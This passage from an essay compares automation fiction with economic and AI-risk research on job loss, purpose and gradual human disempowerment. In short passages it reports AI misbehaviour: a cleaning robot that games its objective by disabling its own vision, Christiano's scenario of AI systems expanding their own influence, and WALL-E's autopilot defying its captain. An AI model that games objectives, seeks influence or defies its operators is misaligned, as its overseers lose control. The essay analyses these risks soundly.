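In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom takes the problem further by distinguishing a world where nobody needs to work from one where effort is pointless in nearly every other part of life too. A retired person today might fill the day with exercise, shopping and looking after children. With sufficiently advanced technology, a pill could keep people fit, and machines could choose better furniture than they could and bring up their children more skilfully. Practising the piano would also lose much of its point if a device could put the skill directly into a person's brain. A player in Danaher's utopia would then have to refuse shortcuts to the skill as well as to the game's goal.

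Bostrom still thinks life could be very good. People would have pleasure, rich experiences, and activities they enjoyed for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals that require the person's own effort, such as climbing a mountain on foot. Other people can supply such goals too. If a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, or a tradition calls for human participants, no machine can do it for you. People could therefore still need one another even when machines can make everything. This arrangement resembles the village in *Manna* where people agree to do without the robots.

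Such purposes are weak because little depends on them. If the friend never gets the song, nobody goes hungry. Wanda might have felt foolish doing the laundry by hand if her husband had broken the washer on purpose to give her something to do.

The refugee trial suggests that people may be less demanding than this. The counting job left the workers' families no better off than the cash would have, but the workers still felt more valuable to their families. However, they believed an aid organisation would use their sheets. A useful follow-up would test whether that belief mattered by telling some workers that nobody would read the sheets.

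### Influence when the state does not need its people

People on a guaranteed income might find plenty to do and still lose their influence over the government that pays them. Governments have had to listen to ordinary people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. No government has yet managed without all three, but some, which political scientists call rentier states, get most of their revenue from oil and gas and need far less from their citizens.

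Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even allowing for how rich they were. One explanation he offered is that a government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously on them, which gives them less reason to demand a say. Another is that it can pay for more police and soldiers. A third is that an oil boom can make a country rich without moving its people into jobs where they learn to organise and bargain. This last explanation is the closest to the stories, because in it people lose power by not doing certain kinds of work.

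*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) tested part of the argument about taxes through an experiment in a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Property tax collectors went only to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. People in those neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or hand in an assessment of its work. Being taxed evidently made some people want a say in government. The experiment could not show whether the government would listen to them.

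In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), Timothy Mitchell argues that coal miners' and railwaymen's ability to cut off a country's energy by refusing to work helped them win votes and welfare. Oil needs fewer workers and flows through pipelines, so strikers have less power to interrupt the supply. The shop workers in *Manna* lose the same kind of power when the robots arrive.

Critics doubt that oil causes dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, and that some were dictatorships long before they drilled for oil. They followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on natural resources did not make countries less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that foreign companies had kept most of the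 profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. They re-examined the data and found that oil hindered moves to democracy only after that change. If they are right, oil's political effect depends on who receives the income, as Brain argues about robots.

Individual countries fit neither side perfectly. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. That is encouraging for democracies that expect to live on income from machines, but Norway still depends on its people, most of whom work and pay high taxes. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax, yet for much of the time since 1963 they have had an elected parliament that could force ministers out. In 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years.

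The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the political claim. A government that does not need its people's money can more easily ignore them, but whether it does depends heavily on existing institutions. The comparison with oil states may understate the danger of AI, because their rulers still need officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, whereas the robot guards in *Manna* cannot.

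A state can also cut the payments it makes to its residents. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor roughly halved it to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Alaskans could at least vote, find a job or move to another state.

People also have to use the power they have. In Marienthal, according to Lazarsfeld, people stopped reading the newspaper even when it was free, and left political organisations that no longer charged them a fee. Denunciations of neighbours to the authorities increased. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) shows that Lazarsfeld's study then supported arguments that the unemployed were politically unreliable, as likely to become reactionaries as revolutionaries. Poverty may have caused much of the withdrawal, as it may have caused the idleness. But if losing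 purpose makes people give up on politics, they could lose their political influence without anybody taking it from them.

### Jobs in 2026

Most people in rich countries still have work, and AI has so far taken little of it away. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs regards the AI layoff wave as delayed and expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an analysis published by the Yale Budget Lab in October that found no clear link between AI use and employment. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that concluded AI was not the main or only cause of unemployment among graduates.

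Other figures suggest that AI has begun to affect employment, though Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, calls the effect smaller than one might expect. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would have produced. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain the gap.

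Young people seem to be the most exposed. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford paper published in 2025 and revised in August 2026, reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others. Losing these jobs could also make it harder for young people to plan their lives. Among the young people of Marienthal, only those who had an apprenticeship described concrete plans for the future.

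Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to spend part of the gains from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The refugee trial's findings on purpose support him. He also argues that full employment gives workers power, because they can demand better conditions when employers compete for them. His plan would work best where people prefer a human, as the customers of Vonnegut's dirty bar did. If a machine could care for patients as well as a person could and they did not mind, the carers might eventually feel like the men around the pothole.

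## What risk analyses before 2019 said about controllable machines

One can check whether analysts missed what the storytellers saw by looking in their work for five concerns the stories raise: people's livelihood, their purpose, how it feels to take orders from a machine all day, who holds political power, and whether anyone can resist. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about nearly all of them before Vonnegut published *Player Piano*.

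### Wiener's mechanical slaves

Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) described automatic machines as a new collection of mechanical slaves, in a passage that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints. The comparison was economic. A slave costs the owner upkeep but no wages, so a free worker competing for the same job cannot ask for much more than the upkeep. Wiener thought machines would put workers in this position without the cruelty of real slavery. He called "competition" the key word, and allowed that having machines do such work might be good for people.

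The following year a large corporation asked Wiener whether to develop automatic controls for industry. He refused to give the technical answer, which was to build a small, cheap computer that could read thermometers and light sensors, move shafts and run almost any production line. In a letter now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he warned the head of the car workers' union that such a machine would lead to "the factory without employees". He expected a crisis in ten to twenty years, or mass unemployment within two if a war made companies hurry.

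Wiener expected somebody else to have the same idea soon, so he offered it to the union. The union could help produce the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served workers, or it could try to suppress the idea. He promised to support either choice and wanted no payment. The shareholders in *Manna* do something like the first, and the rioters in Ilium try the second. Wiener's approaches to the unions achieved little.

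Wiener (1950) made this argument to the general public in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He expected machines to replace both office and manual workers wherever a job needed only simple judgement. He thought the corner grocery would be safe because it was too small to pay for the equipment. Burger-G avoids this limit by putting the same software in every restaurant. Wiener predicted a depression that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke" and might ruin even the industries that had bought the machines, although a quick industrialist could take his profit and get out first. In a 1949 essay quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that routine factory workers might not be worth hiring at any price. The New York Times did not print the essay until decades later.

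Wiener also distinguished machines that seize power from machines that serve the powerful. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, had reviewed *Cybernetics* and imagined a governing machine that would predict people's behaviour and make the state the best-informed player in every contest. Wiener answered that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity. He thought the real danger was that one group of people would use machines "helpless by themselves" to increase its control over everyone else. He also warned that politicians might govern just as mechanically without any machine.

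Wiener objected to employers who treated people like machine parts. According to Steve Heims's introduction to a later reprint, the 1950 edition presented the whole book as a protest against this, and criticised organisations in which all orders come from above and none go back up. Work under Manna fits that description, although Wiener did not imagine a computer giving the orders. The 1954 edition is less political. By then Wiener had met business managers who shared some of his worries, and he felt less pessimistic.

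He had less to say about purpose. He expected machines to end deadly dull factory work and thought they could give people the leisure to develop themselves, but he feared the results might be as trivial as most radio and films. He thought Americans had plenty of "know-how" and little "know-what", a sense of what their purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and cared only about the mechanism.

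Wiener worried about misspecified objectives too. He recalled a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. Later researchers on AI risk took up this worry much more readily than the one about jobs. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a contributor's post for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute project, says that Wiener's fear of literal-minded machines parallels the institute's concerns, but calls his forecast about employment naive.

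The post borrows a simple example of an argument familiar from the post-war boom, that labour-saving machines need not cause unemployment. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so thirty units make ten hot dogs in buns. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, some workers can move to baking buns, and the same thirty units make fifteen.

But neither the example nor the boom involves machines that could do almost any job, and one commenter argued that Wiener had such machines in mind. If so, Wiener was badly wrong about the timing but not necessarily about the economics. The post's author replied that the case of Wiener and automation was not very relevant to the project.

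### The passage that Bill Joy quoted

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought some of the same fears to a large audience. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, had been troubled by a passage quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Only on the next page did Kurzweil reveal that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the attacks criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

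Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two possibilities. In one, people let machines make one decision after another because each brings better results than their own. Eventually, like Forster's characters, they find the system too complicated to run and depend on it too much to switch it off. This happens without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it.

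In Kaczynski's other scenario, people keep control of the machines, but a tiny elite controls the large systems and everybody else controls only things like their own cars. The elite no longer needs other people's work. A ruthless elite may kill them, and a humane one may persuade them to have fewer children until they die out. A soft-hearted elite would see to everyone's physical needs, give everyone a wholesome hobby and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought life would then be so purposeless that people would need psychological or biological engineering to bear it, and that they might be happy but would not be free.

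The passage comes from a manifesto that newspapers published in 1995, thirty years before the thesis of gradual disempowerment. It covers purpose and political power directly, and one sentence describes what happens to people who object. It gives no evidence that an elite would end up in charge, or that people would find such a life purposeless. Evidence from retirement makes the second claim doubtful, at least for people who have worked. The manifesto's author had also committed crimes, which gave later writers an obvious reason not to build on it.

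Joy found support in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and so push their prices beyond what people could afford. Moravec thought governments could hold this off, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output and supporting people "in high style". When Joy raised Kurzweil's vision of people merging with robots with his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which is much what Anita Proteus tells her husband.

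Joy worried mainly that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious person could do enormous damage. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that some people nevertheless pounced on the Kaczynski quotation. Joy's essay made the idea of an elite with obedient machines famous, but he needed remedies for machines that spread out of control.

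### When a wage no longer keeps a person alive

Economists were working out the conditions under which Wiener would be right. Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, starts from two effects that machines have on wages. A machine can complement workers by doing one job well, which makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, or it can replace workers. The first effect is stronger while computers do only a few jobs, so wages rise with the economy, but the second can become stronger once computers can do most jobs.

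At that point no employer will pay a person more than it costs to use a machine for the same work. The machine's owner has to earn interest on the purchase price and make up for the machine's falling value, so:

yearly cost of a machine = price × (interest rate + rate at which the price falls)

If the price keeps falling, the most a person can earn falls with it, however fast the economy grows.

Suppose that a machine able to do one person's job costs $100,000 and that interest is 5%. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. The machine then costs $40,000 a year in interest and lost value. Interest would probably be higher in a booming economy, which would raise the starting figure but not slow its fall. In Hanson's illustration, machine workers also make the whole economy double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The table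 adds a person who owns enough capital to receive $2,000 a year at the start and who keeps the same share of all capital by reinvesting part of the income.

| Years after machines can do the job | Most an employer will pay a person | Income from the person's capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $8,000 |
| 6 | $5,000 | $32,000 |

If staying alive costs $10,000 a year, wages fall below that level after four years. A person with no capital then needs help to survive, while one who began with a little is comfortable and getting richer. This is a mathematical version of the argument about ownership that Marshall Brain made two years later in *Manna*. It assumes that people can keep what they own, which *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) disputed.

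Hanson allows one important exception: wages can keep rising with the economy if people insist on getting some services from humans, perhaps for status. The customers of Vonnegut's dirty bar, for example, would keep its bartender well paid. One of Hanson's equations includes the fulfilment people get from working, but he uses it only to calculate how many hours they would choose to work.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes life in such an economy. The workers are emulations, computer models of particular human brains, which employers can copy. Competition keeps their wages so low that most can barely afford to exist, even though they work for half or more of their waking hours. Bosses run faster than their staff, and an emulation that has an unusual experience must suspect that it is in a simulation designed to test its loyalty. Hanson writes a great deal about the daily life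 of emulations under management but mostly ignores biological humans, who live far from the cities, most of them comfortably retired on their investments.

People have to acquire investments before their wages disappear. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), Sachs and Kotlikoff modelled an economy in which everybody is unskilled when young and saves part of their wages to buy skills and machines for old age. In their example, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive, and the wage of the young drops from 5.10 to 2.53. The old, who own the machines and skills, do very well, but the young save less, so the next generation inherits an economy with less capital and earns even lower wages.

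Total output ends up higher than before, yet every generation after the lucky one is worse off. A government could leave everyone better off by transferring some of the lucky generation's windfall to later ones. Sachs and Kotlikoff also suggest why their colleagues had laughed at such fears. Wages had risen for a long time, and economists often used a convenient production formula that guarantees better machines will raise wages.

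Other models differed on how long the damage would last. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, found that machines could weaken demand for what they produce, and that well-targeted redistribution could prevent this. In the main model of Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), real wages fall and then recover, but the recovery can easily take generations.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz imagine people buying insurance before they know whether they will be workers or inventors. Everyone would want cover against being a worker whose skills a machine makes worthless, and the winners would pay the losers. Nobody can buy such a policy in reality, so a government that redistributes income provides what an ideal market would have. If machines can replace labour without limit, the gains eventually go to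 the owners of whatever remains scarce. Taxing that scarce resource does little harm, because nobody can respond by producing less of it.

Korinek and Stiglitz also say that jobs can provide meaning as well as wages, so subsidising jobs may be better than handing out money. They expect workers to rationally oppose new technology if compensating them is too costly. The difficulty in *Manna* is entirely political, but Korinek and Stiglitz leave politics outside their paper and, in a footnote, call it perhaps the more difficult question.

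### Many owners and no ruler

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) probably did more than any other book to make people take seriously the idea of machines escaping control. But one of its fifteen chapters covers multipolar outcomes, in which many actors hold advanced AI and none controls the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, notes that such an outcome could arise naturally or because people chose it for safety. Even if each actor controlled its own machines perfectly, the result could be one that nobody chose, as in the story *Manna*, where Burger-G's competitors all had to buy the Manna software.

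In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom begins by comparing human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs at first made horses more useful, but cars and tractors then replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. The number later recovered to almost 10 million because Americans had become rich enough to keep horses for pleasure. Some human workers might survive the same way. Buyers today sometimes pay extra for things made by indigenous people, and future customers might prefer human artists, athletes or leaders.

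Unlike horses, people can own shares. Bostrom says that about 30% of income has long gone to the owners of capital and most of the rest to workers. If machines did all the work, owners would receive almost all income, and the economy would be vastly larger. A person with modest savings could become extremely rich without earning any wages.

Many people have no savings. Bostrom mentions that in Denmark and Sweden, two of the world's richest countries, about 30% of people report debts larger than their assets. Some people without savings might benefit through a pension fund, and others through charity, since a tiny fraction of such enormous fortunes would support a great many people. But charity depends on the rich giving that fraction, and Burt says in the dormitory that people with swimming pools rarely do, even when it would cost them little.

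Bostrom then asks whether population growth would eventually use up the riches. For most of history, roughly as the economist Thomas Malthus described, the population grew whenever output did, until most people had just enough to survive and raise two children. Industrial output has grown faster than population for the past two centuries, but that could change, because families or groups that choose to have many children will make up a growing share of the population, even if most people choose to have few.

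A growing number of heirs could use up a fortune. Suppose a family fund pays a thousand times what one person needs to live on and has stopped growing. If the number of heirs doubles every generation, after ten generations each will get barely enough to live on. That would take people about three centuries, but software minds that count as heirs could double their number ten times in an afternoon by copying themselves.

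The danger is greater when everyone has an equal claim on a common fund, because each new arrival then reduces everybody's income. If children instead depend on what their own parents leave them, small families can stay rich while large ones become poor. Brain's stipend protects people who have no inheritance, but it could survive rapid population growth only if somebody limited births or decided who, or what, counted as a citizen.

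In the poorest version of this future, most people live in idleness on small savings or government payments. Bostrom also considers digital workers, including whether they might accept a kind of voluntary slavery and whether the most efficient work would be enjoyable. Like Hanson, he says more about the working lives of software than about those of people.

Bostrom's chapter is good evidence that researchers studying AI risk did not think only about rebellious machines. Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, likewise forecast that human wages would probably fall to very low levels and that human values would not be the only ones to shape the future. But Bostrom's comfortable shareholders need somebody to enforce their property rights, and he says little about how they would get a government to do so when nobody needs their work.

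### Accidents and attacks

Paul Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which is about accidents and does not discuss wages. It defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. Its main example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or disable its own vision so that it cannot see any mess. The paper proposes research on five problems: harmful side effects, cheating on the objective, supervision when people can't check everything, safe experimentation, and unfamiliar surroundings.

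*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, is about people who use AI to threaten the security of others. It considers attacks on computers, physical attacks, and political threats such as a state watching its citizens and suppressing dissent. The last category covers the cameras and microphones in the later part of *Manna* and some of the reasons nobody there can organise a protest.

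Neither document covers Burger-G's first restaurant, because the software did what the company ordered and the company was not attacking anyone. For the same reasons, neither covers Bud Calhoun's gadget or a robot that cleans perfectly and puts a cleaner out of work.

These omissions were deliberate, and both documents acknowledge them. *Concrete Problems* supports work on economics and policy but treats accidents as a separate problem. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* explicitly excludes mass unemployment and dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, though it calls such threats important. There were good reasons for this narrower scope, since an engineer can test whether a robot breaks a vase and a security team can defend against a known kind of attack, but neither has much to contribute to a dispute over who should own the robots.

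The narrowing became a problem when people treated the two categories as a complete list of what could go wrong. Researchers' wording made this easy. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects dozens of earlier definitions of the problem of controlling or aligning AI, and nearly all of them concern whether a machine will do what its operators, its users or "humans" want. A definition that refers to humans in general groups Burger-G's founder with the girl with the mop, as if they wanted the same things. Worley, whom Yampolskiy quotes, did notice this difficulty and asked whether an AI would do things that some people want and others don't.

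Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) is a partial exception. It covers job losses, inequality and governments that AI could make almost impossible to overthrow. It also describes how competition could erode what people value without anyone intending it. It mostly lists questions for others to answer.

These groups of writers left out much of what the stories describe. The economists calculated what it would cost to compensate workers but did not explain why anybody would pay, and the security researchers studied oppressive governments and left unemployment to the economists. Hardly any of them considered the shop worker instructed by a voice in his ear, though historians such as Noble had been writing for decades about how managers use machines to control people at work. Several writers mentioned resistance, but only Wiener asked a union what it wanted to do.

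In the table, "touched on" means that a text raises the matter in passing, or discusses it only for software workers.

| Text | Livelihood | Purpose | Daily subjection to management | Political power | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1948–1950 | Covered | Touched on | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Kaczynski's passage in Joy | Touched on | Covered | Absent | Covered | Touched on |
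| Hanson's growth model | Covered | Touched on | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| *The Age of Em* | Covered | Touched on | Touched on | Touched on | Touched on |
| Sachs and Kotlikoff | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Covered | Touched on | Absent | Absent (set aside by name) | Touched on |
| *Superintelligence*, chapter 11 | Covered | Touched on | Touched on | Touched on | Absent |
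| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Absent (set aside by name) | Absent | Absent | Covered | Touched on |
| Dafoe's agenda | Covered | Absent | Absent | Covered | Touched on |

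## What the stories share and how later theory compares

In all six works, people adopt the machines for reasons that seem good. Aurora Underhill accepts a free trial, Burger-G wants clean restrooms, and Forster's characters like having a warm bath at the press of a button. The harm comes later, when the decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise, the works differ more than their common theme suggests.

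| Work | Whom the machines obey | Who owns them | First loss | Resistance | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* | Their users, within a fixed set of buttons | Unclear; committees run the Machine | Agency, as strength and skill fade | Kuno climbs to the surface alone | Perhaps the surface, for people the narrator never shows |
| *With Folded Hands* | Their own rule, the Prime Directive | The Humanoid Institute, which also takes its clients' property | Livelihood, then agency within days | Sledge's weapon fails | None |
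| *Player Piano* | A production plan that a computer calculates | Private companies, which the government taxes | Purpose, as jobs disappear | An armed revolt fails | None that anyone tries for long |
| *The Midas Plague* | A production system that nobody slows down | Unclear; the government assigns the goods | Purpose, then control of free time | People forge stamps and cheat on quotas | Robots do the consuming |
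| *Manna* | The companies that buy the software | Companies and the rich; in Australia, all residents equally | Agency at work, then livelihood | The authorities jail anyone who discusses a protest | A share in the Australia Project |
| Citrini's 2026 scenario | The companies that use the AI | AI suppliers and their business customers | Livelihood | Politicians argue about remedies | A tax or a public dividend, if politicians agree on one |

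Vonnegut and Brain disagree most about what happens to people whose work nobody needs. The Hagstrohms have a house, a car and insurance, and they are ashamed of how little they do. Jacob has a bunk in a windowless building, and robots turn him back if he walks too far. Neither author fully explains why Vonnegut's rulers are so much more generous than Brain's, but the settings suggest a reason. Vonnegut's government still depends on human soldiers and police, and because of past riots it trains its troops at home with wooden rifles. It can still fear its people, so it has some reason to keep them comfortable even though it no longer needs their work. Brain's owners have robot guards, so they have less reason to do the same.

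The order of the losses affects who would notice them. A government that watched only the unemployment rate would see the trouble in Citrini's America within months. It would miss Brian's trouble in *Manna* and the road gang's in Ilium, because they all have jobs.

Open resistance fails in every story where a character tries it. Morey Fry gets what he wants, but only by finding a way to keep the factories running. Jacob gets out of the dormitory because its owners do not mind losing him.

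### Forerunners, and a film about weak people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the fullest theoretical account of how people could lose their influence without a takeover, and they credit several earlier writers, including Paul Christiano. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of things that matter more and are harder to measure. A police force judged on reported crimes, for example, can improve its figures by making crimes harder to report. The pizza chain's driving score has the same fault on a small scale. Christiano rejected the stock picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, but the other half of his essay is closer to a revolt story, because in it some AI systems learn to expand their own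 influence.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger described a different path, which they called economic displacement, in their 2020 research agenda, ARCHES. Companies that run without people trade only among themselves, like those on the planet in "A Disneyland Without Children", and people lose their leverage over the companies. Critch and Krueger thought the companies' pollution and use of resources could kill people unless somebody made them leave room for people, but that the displacement alone would not.

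The agenda also listed enfeeblement, in which people grow weaker in body or mind because machines do so much for them. This is Forster's subject, but later writers on AI risk illustrated it with *WALL-E*, a 2008 Pixar film whose people live on a spaceship, ride in hovering chairs and can barely stand. The ship's autopilot defies the captain because it is following a centuries-old order from the head of the company that built the ship. The film is an odd choice for a warning about irreversible decline, since the captain struggles to his feet, switches off the autopilot and takes everyone home to plant crops. Forster's story would have made the point better, because nobody in it recovers in time.

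### The six claims

Kulveit and his co-authors use "alignment" more broadly than most engineers do. For them, an economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
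3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a rich industry buys political influence and uses it to get richer.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

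The argument depends mostly on the unintended influence in the second claim. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and the buyer has money because somebody else wants the buyer's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. If AI can do nearly all the work, the people whose wants the economy now serves will no longer get money from wages.

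Some of the damage could begin before the machines are ready. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and students have little reason to invest in a skill they expect a machine to acquire soon. That leaves fewer skilled people, which makes the machine more attractive when it arrives. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire a person, but have few such obligations when they use software.

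Culture is harder to picture. The paper treats beliefs, songs and customs as things that compete to spread from person to person. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a belief could become. Machines that write, choose and pass on ideas would remove that limit. The paper's example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring Sydney out in another company's model. The case shows that a pattern can spread through machines, but it is weak evidence of danger because Sydney did little harm and companies now adjust their models to keep such characters from appearing.

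Kulveit and his co-authors cite oil-rich governments as an example of states that need little from their citizens. They add that a government risks a coup if it mistreats the families its soldiers come from. AI could weaken that restraint while making surveillance cheaper. It might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to understand. Elections could continue throughout, as in *Player Piano*.

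### Losing a share and losing everything

The paper separates relative disempowerment, in which people live well but matter less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are prosperous but direct a shrinking part of what the economy does | People cannot afford land, energy or food |
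| Culture | Human art thrives at the edge of a culture that machines mostly make | Ideas hostile to people spread without needing human believers |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes change little | The state treats people as a nuisance, under laws they cannot understand |

Kulveit and his co-authors give the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative cultural loss. Some Indigenous art is more elaborate and widely shared than ever, but Indigenous cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

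Ilium fits the left-hand column well. The dormitories in Brain's story fit neither column, because the robots feed the residents three times a day even though the residents have no influence.

A loss of influence is also worse if nobody can undo it, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. It defines people as permanently disempowered only when they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People who are numerous and rich could still meet this definition. Jacob has less influence than Edgar Hagstrohm, but Edgar's position may be just as permanent if the authorities never allow another revolt after the one in Ilium.

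David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects people to be comfortable at first. He told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that nearly all goods and services might become cheap, and that people might enjoy luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. The frightening phase would begin when something basic, perhaps land or power, became scarce again. He imagines a family living happily on an acre, slightly more than each shareholder has in *Manna*, and a government that comes to regard this as decadent because the same acre could be used to run millions of virtual minds.

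### When the owners lose too

Competition forces Burger-G's rivals to buy the software, but it leaves the chain's founder richer than ever. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that competition also threatens the power of people in the founder's position. Once software also chooses investments and suppliers better than the founder can, a chain that waits for the founder's approval will lose to one that doesn't. The founder may keep the title and the money while making fewer and fewer decisions that matter.

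This could start well before AI runs companies alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI. Such a team can win because it is faster, even if its output reflects its human members' values less faithfully than their own work would. Important work would then drift away from what people value, even with a person on every team.

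Under the theory, the stipend for everyone that Brain proposed also has a drawback, because it gives the government power over the citizens who live on its payments. Redistribution repairs the economy by making people more dependent on the state at a time when the state needs them less. The stories rarely trace effects from one institution to another in this way. Citrini's memo does trace a loss from wages to mortgages to tax receipts, but it ends before voters lose their influence.

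Kulveit and his co-authors admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, since the more a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it.

### What a measurement would miss

The paper proposes detecting disempowerment by tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. None of these measures would detect what is wrong with Brian's job, in which software tells him what to do every thirty seconds, because he draws a wage, people decided to buy the software, and it decides only where he walks and how long he may talk to a customer. The theory is about influence over whole societies and barely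 addresses this kind of control over a single worker.

The paper also says little about rank, which makes life in Ilium humiliating even for people who have enough to live on. Its account of relative disempowerment would count Edgar's income as a success and leave out his shame in front of his son, although evidence on retirement suggests that the status of people without work matters a good deal to how they feel.

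The paper treats rebellion as a last resort that surveillance may take away. Vonnegut's rebels win the city of Ilium for a day, but they lose it because they planned badly, the mob will not listen and people enjoy repairing machines. A population could therefore keep the power to revolt and still be unable to use it well.

### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that the theory portrays people as far too passive. He examines the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors alongside a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up to a collapse. He objects that both include only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people see what is happening, organise and push back, which can slow a technology or redirect it.

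His main examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when labourers attacked threshing machines. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules about AI. Jedlička expects some people to become attached to the AI industry because their livelihoods depend on it, and others to define themselves by opposing it. Many of the displaced will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Responses will also differ between the United States, China and the European Union, so he doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world.

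The expectation of very powerful AI could provoke laws, strikes or violence that change how AI develops before it becomes powerful. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". It resembles a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail, whatever the state of its accounts.

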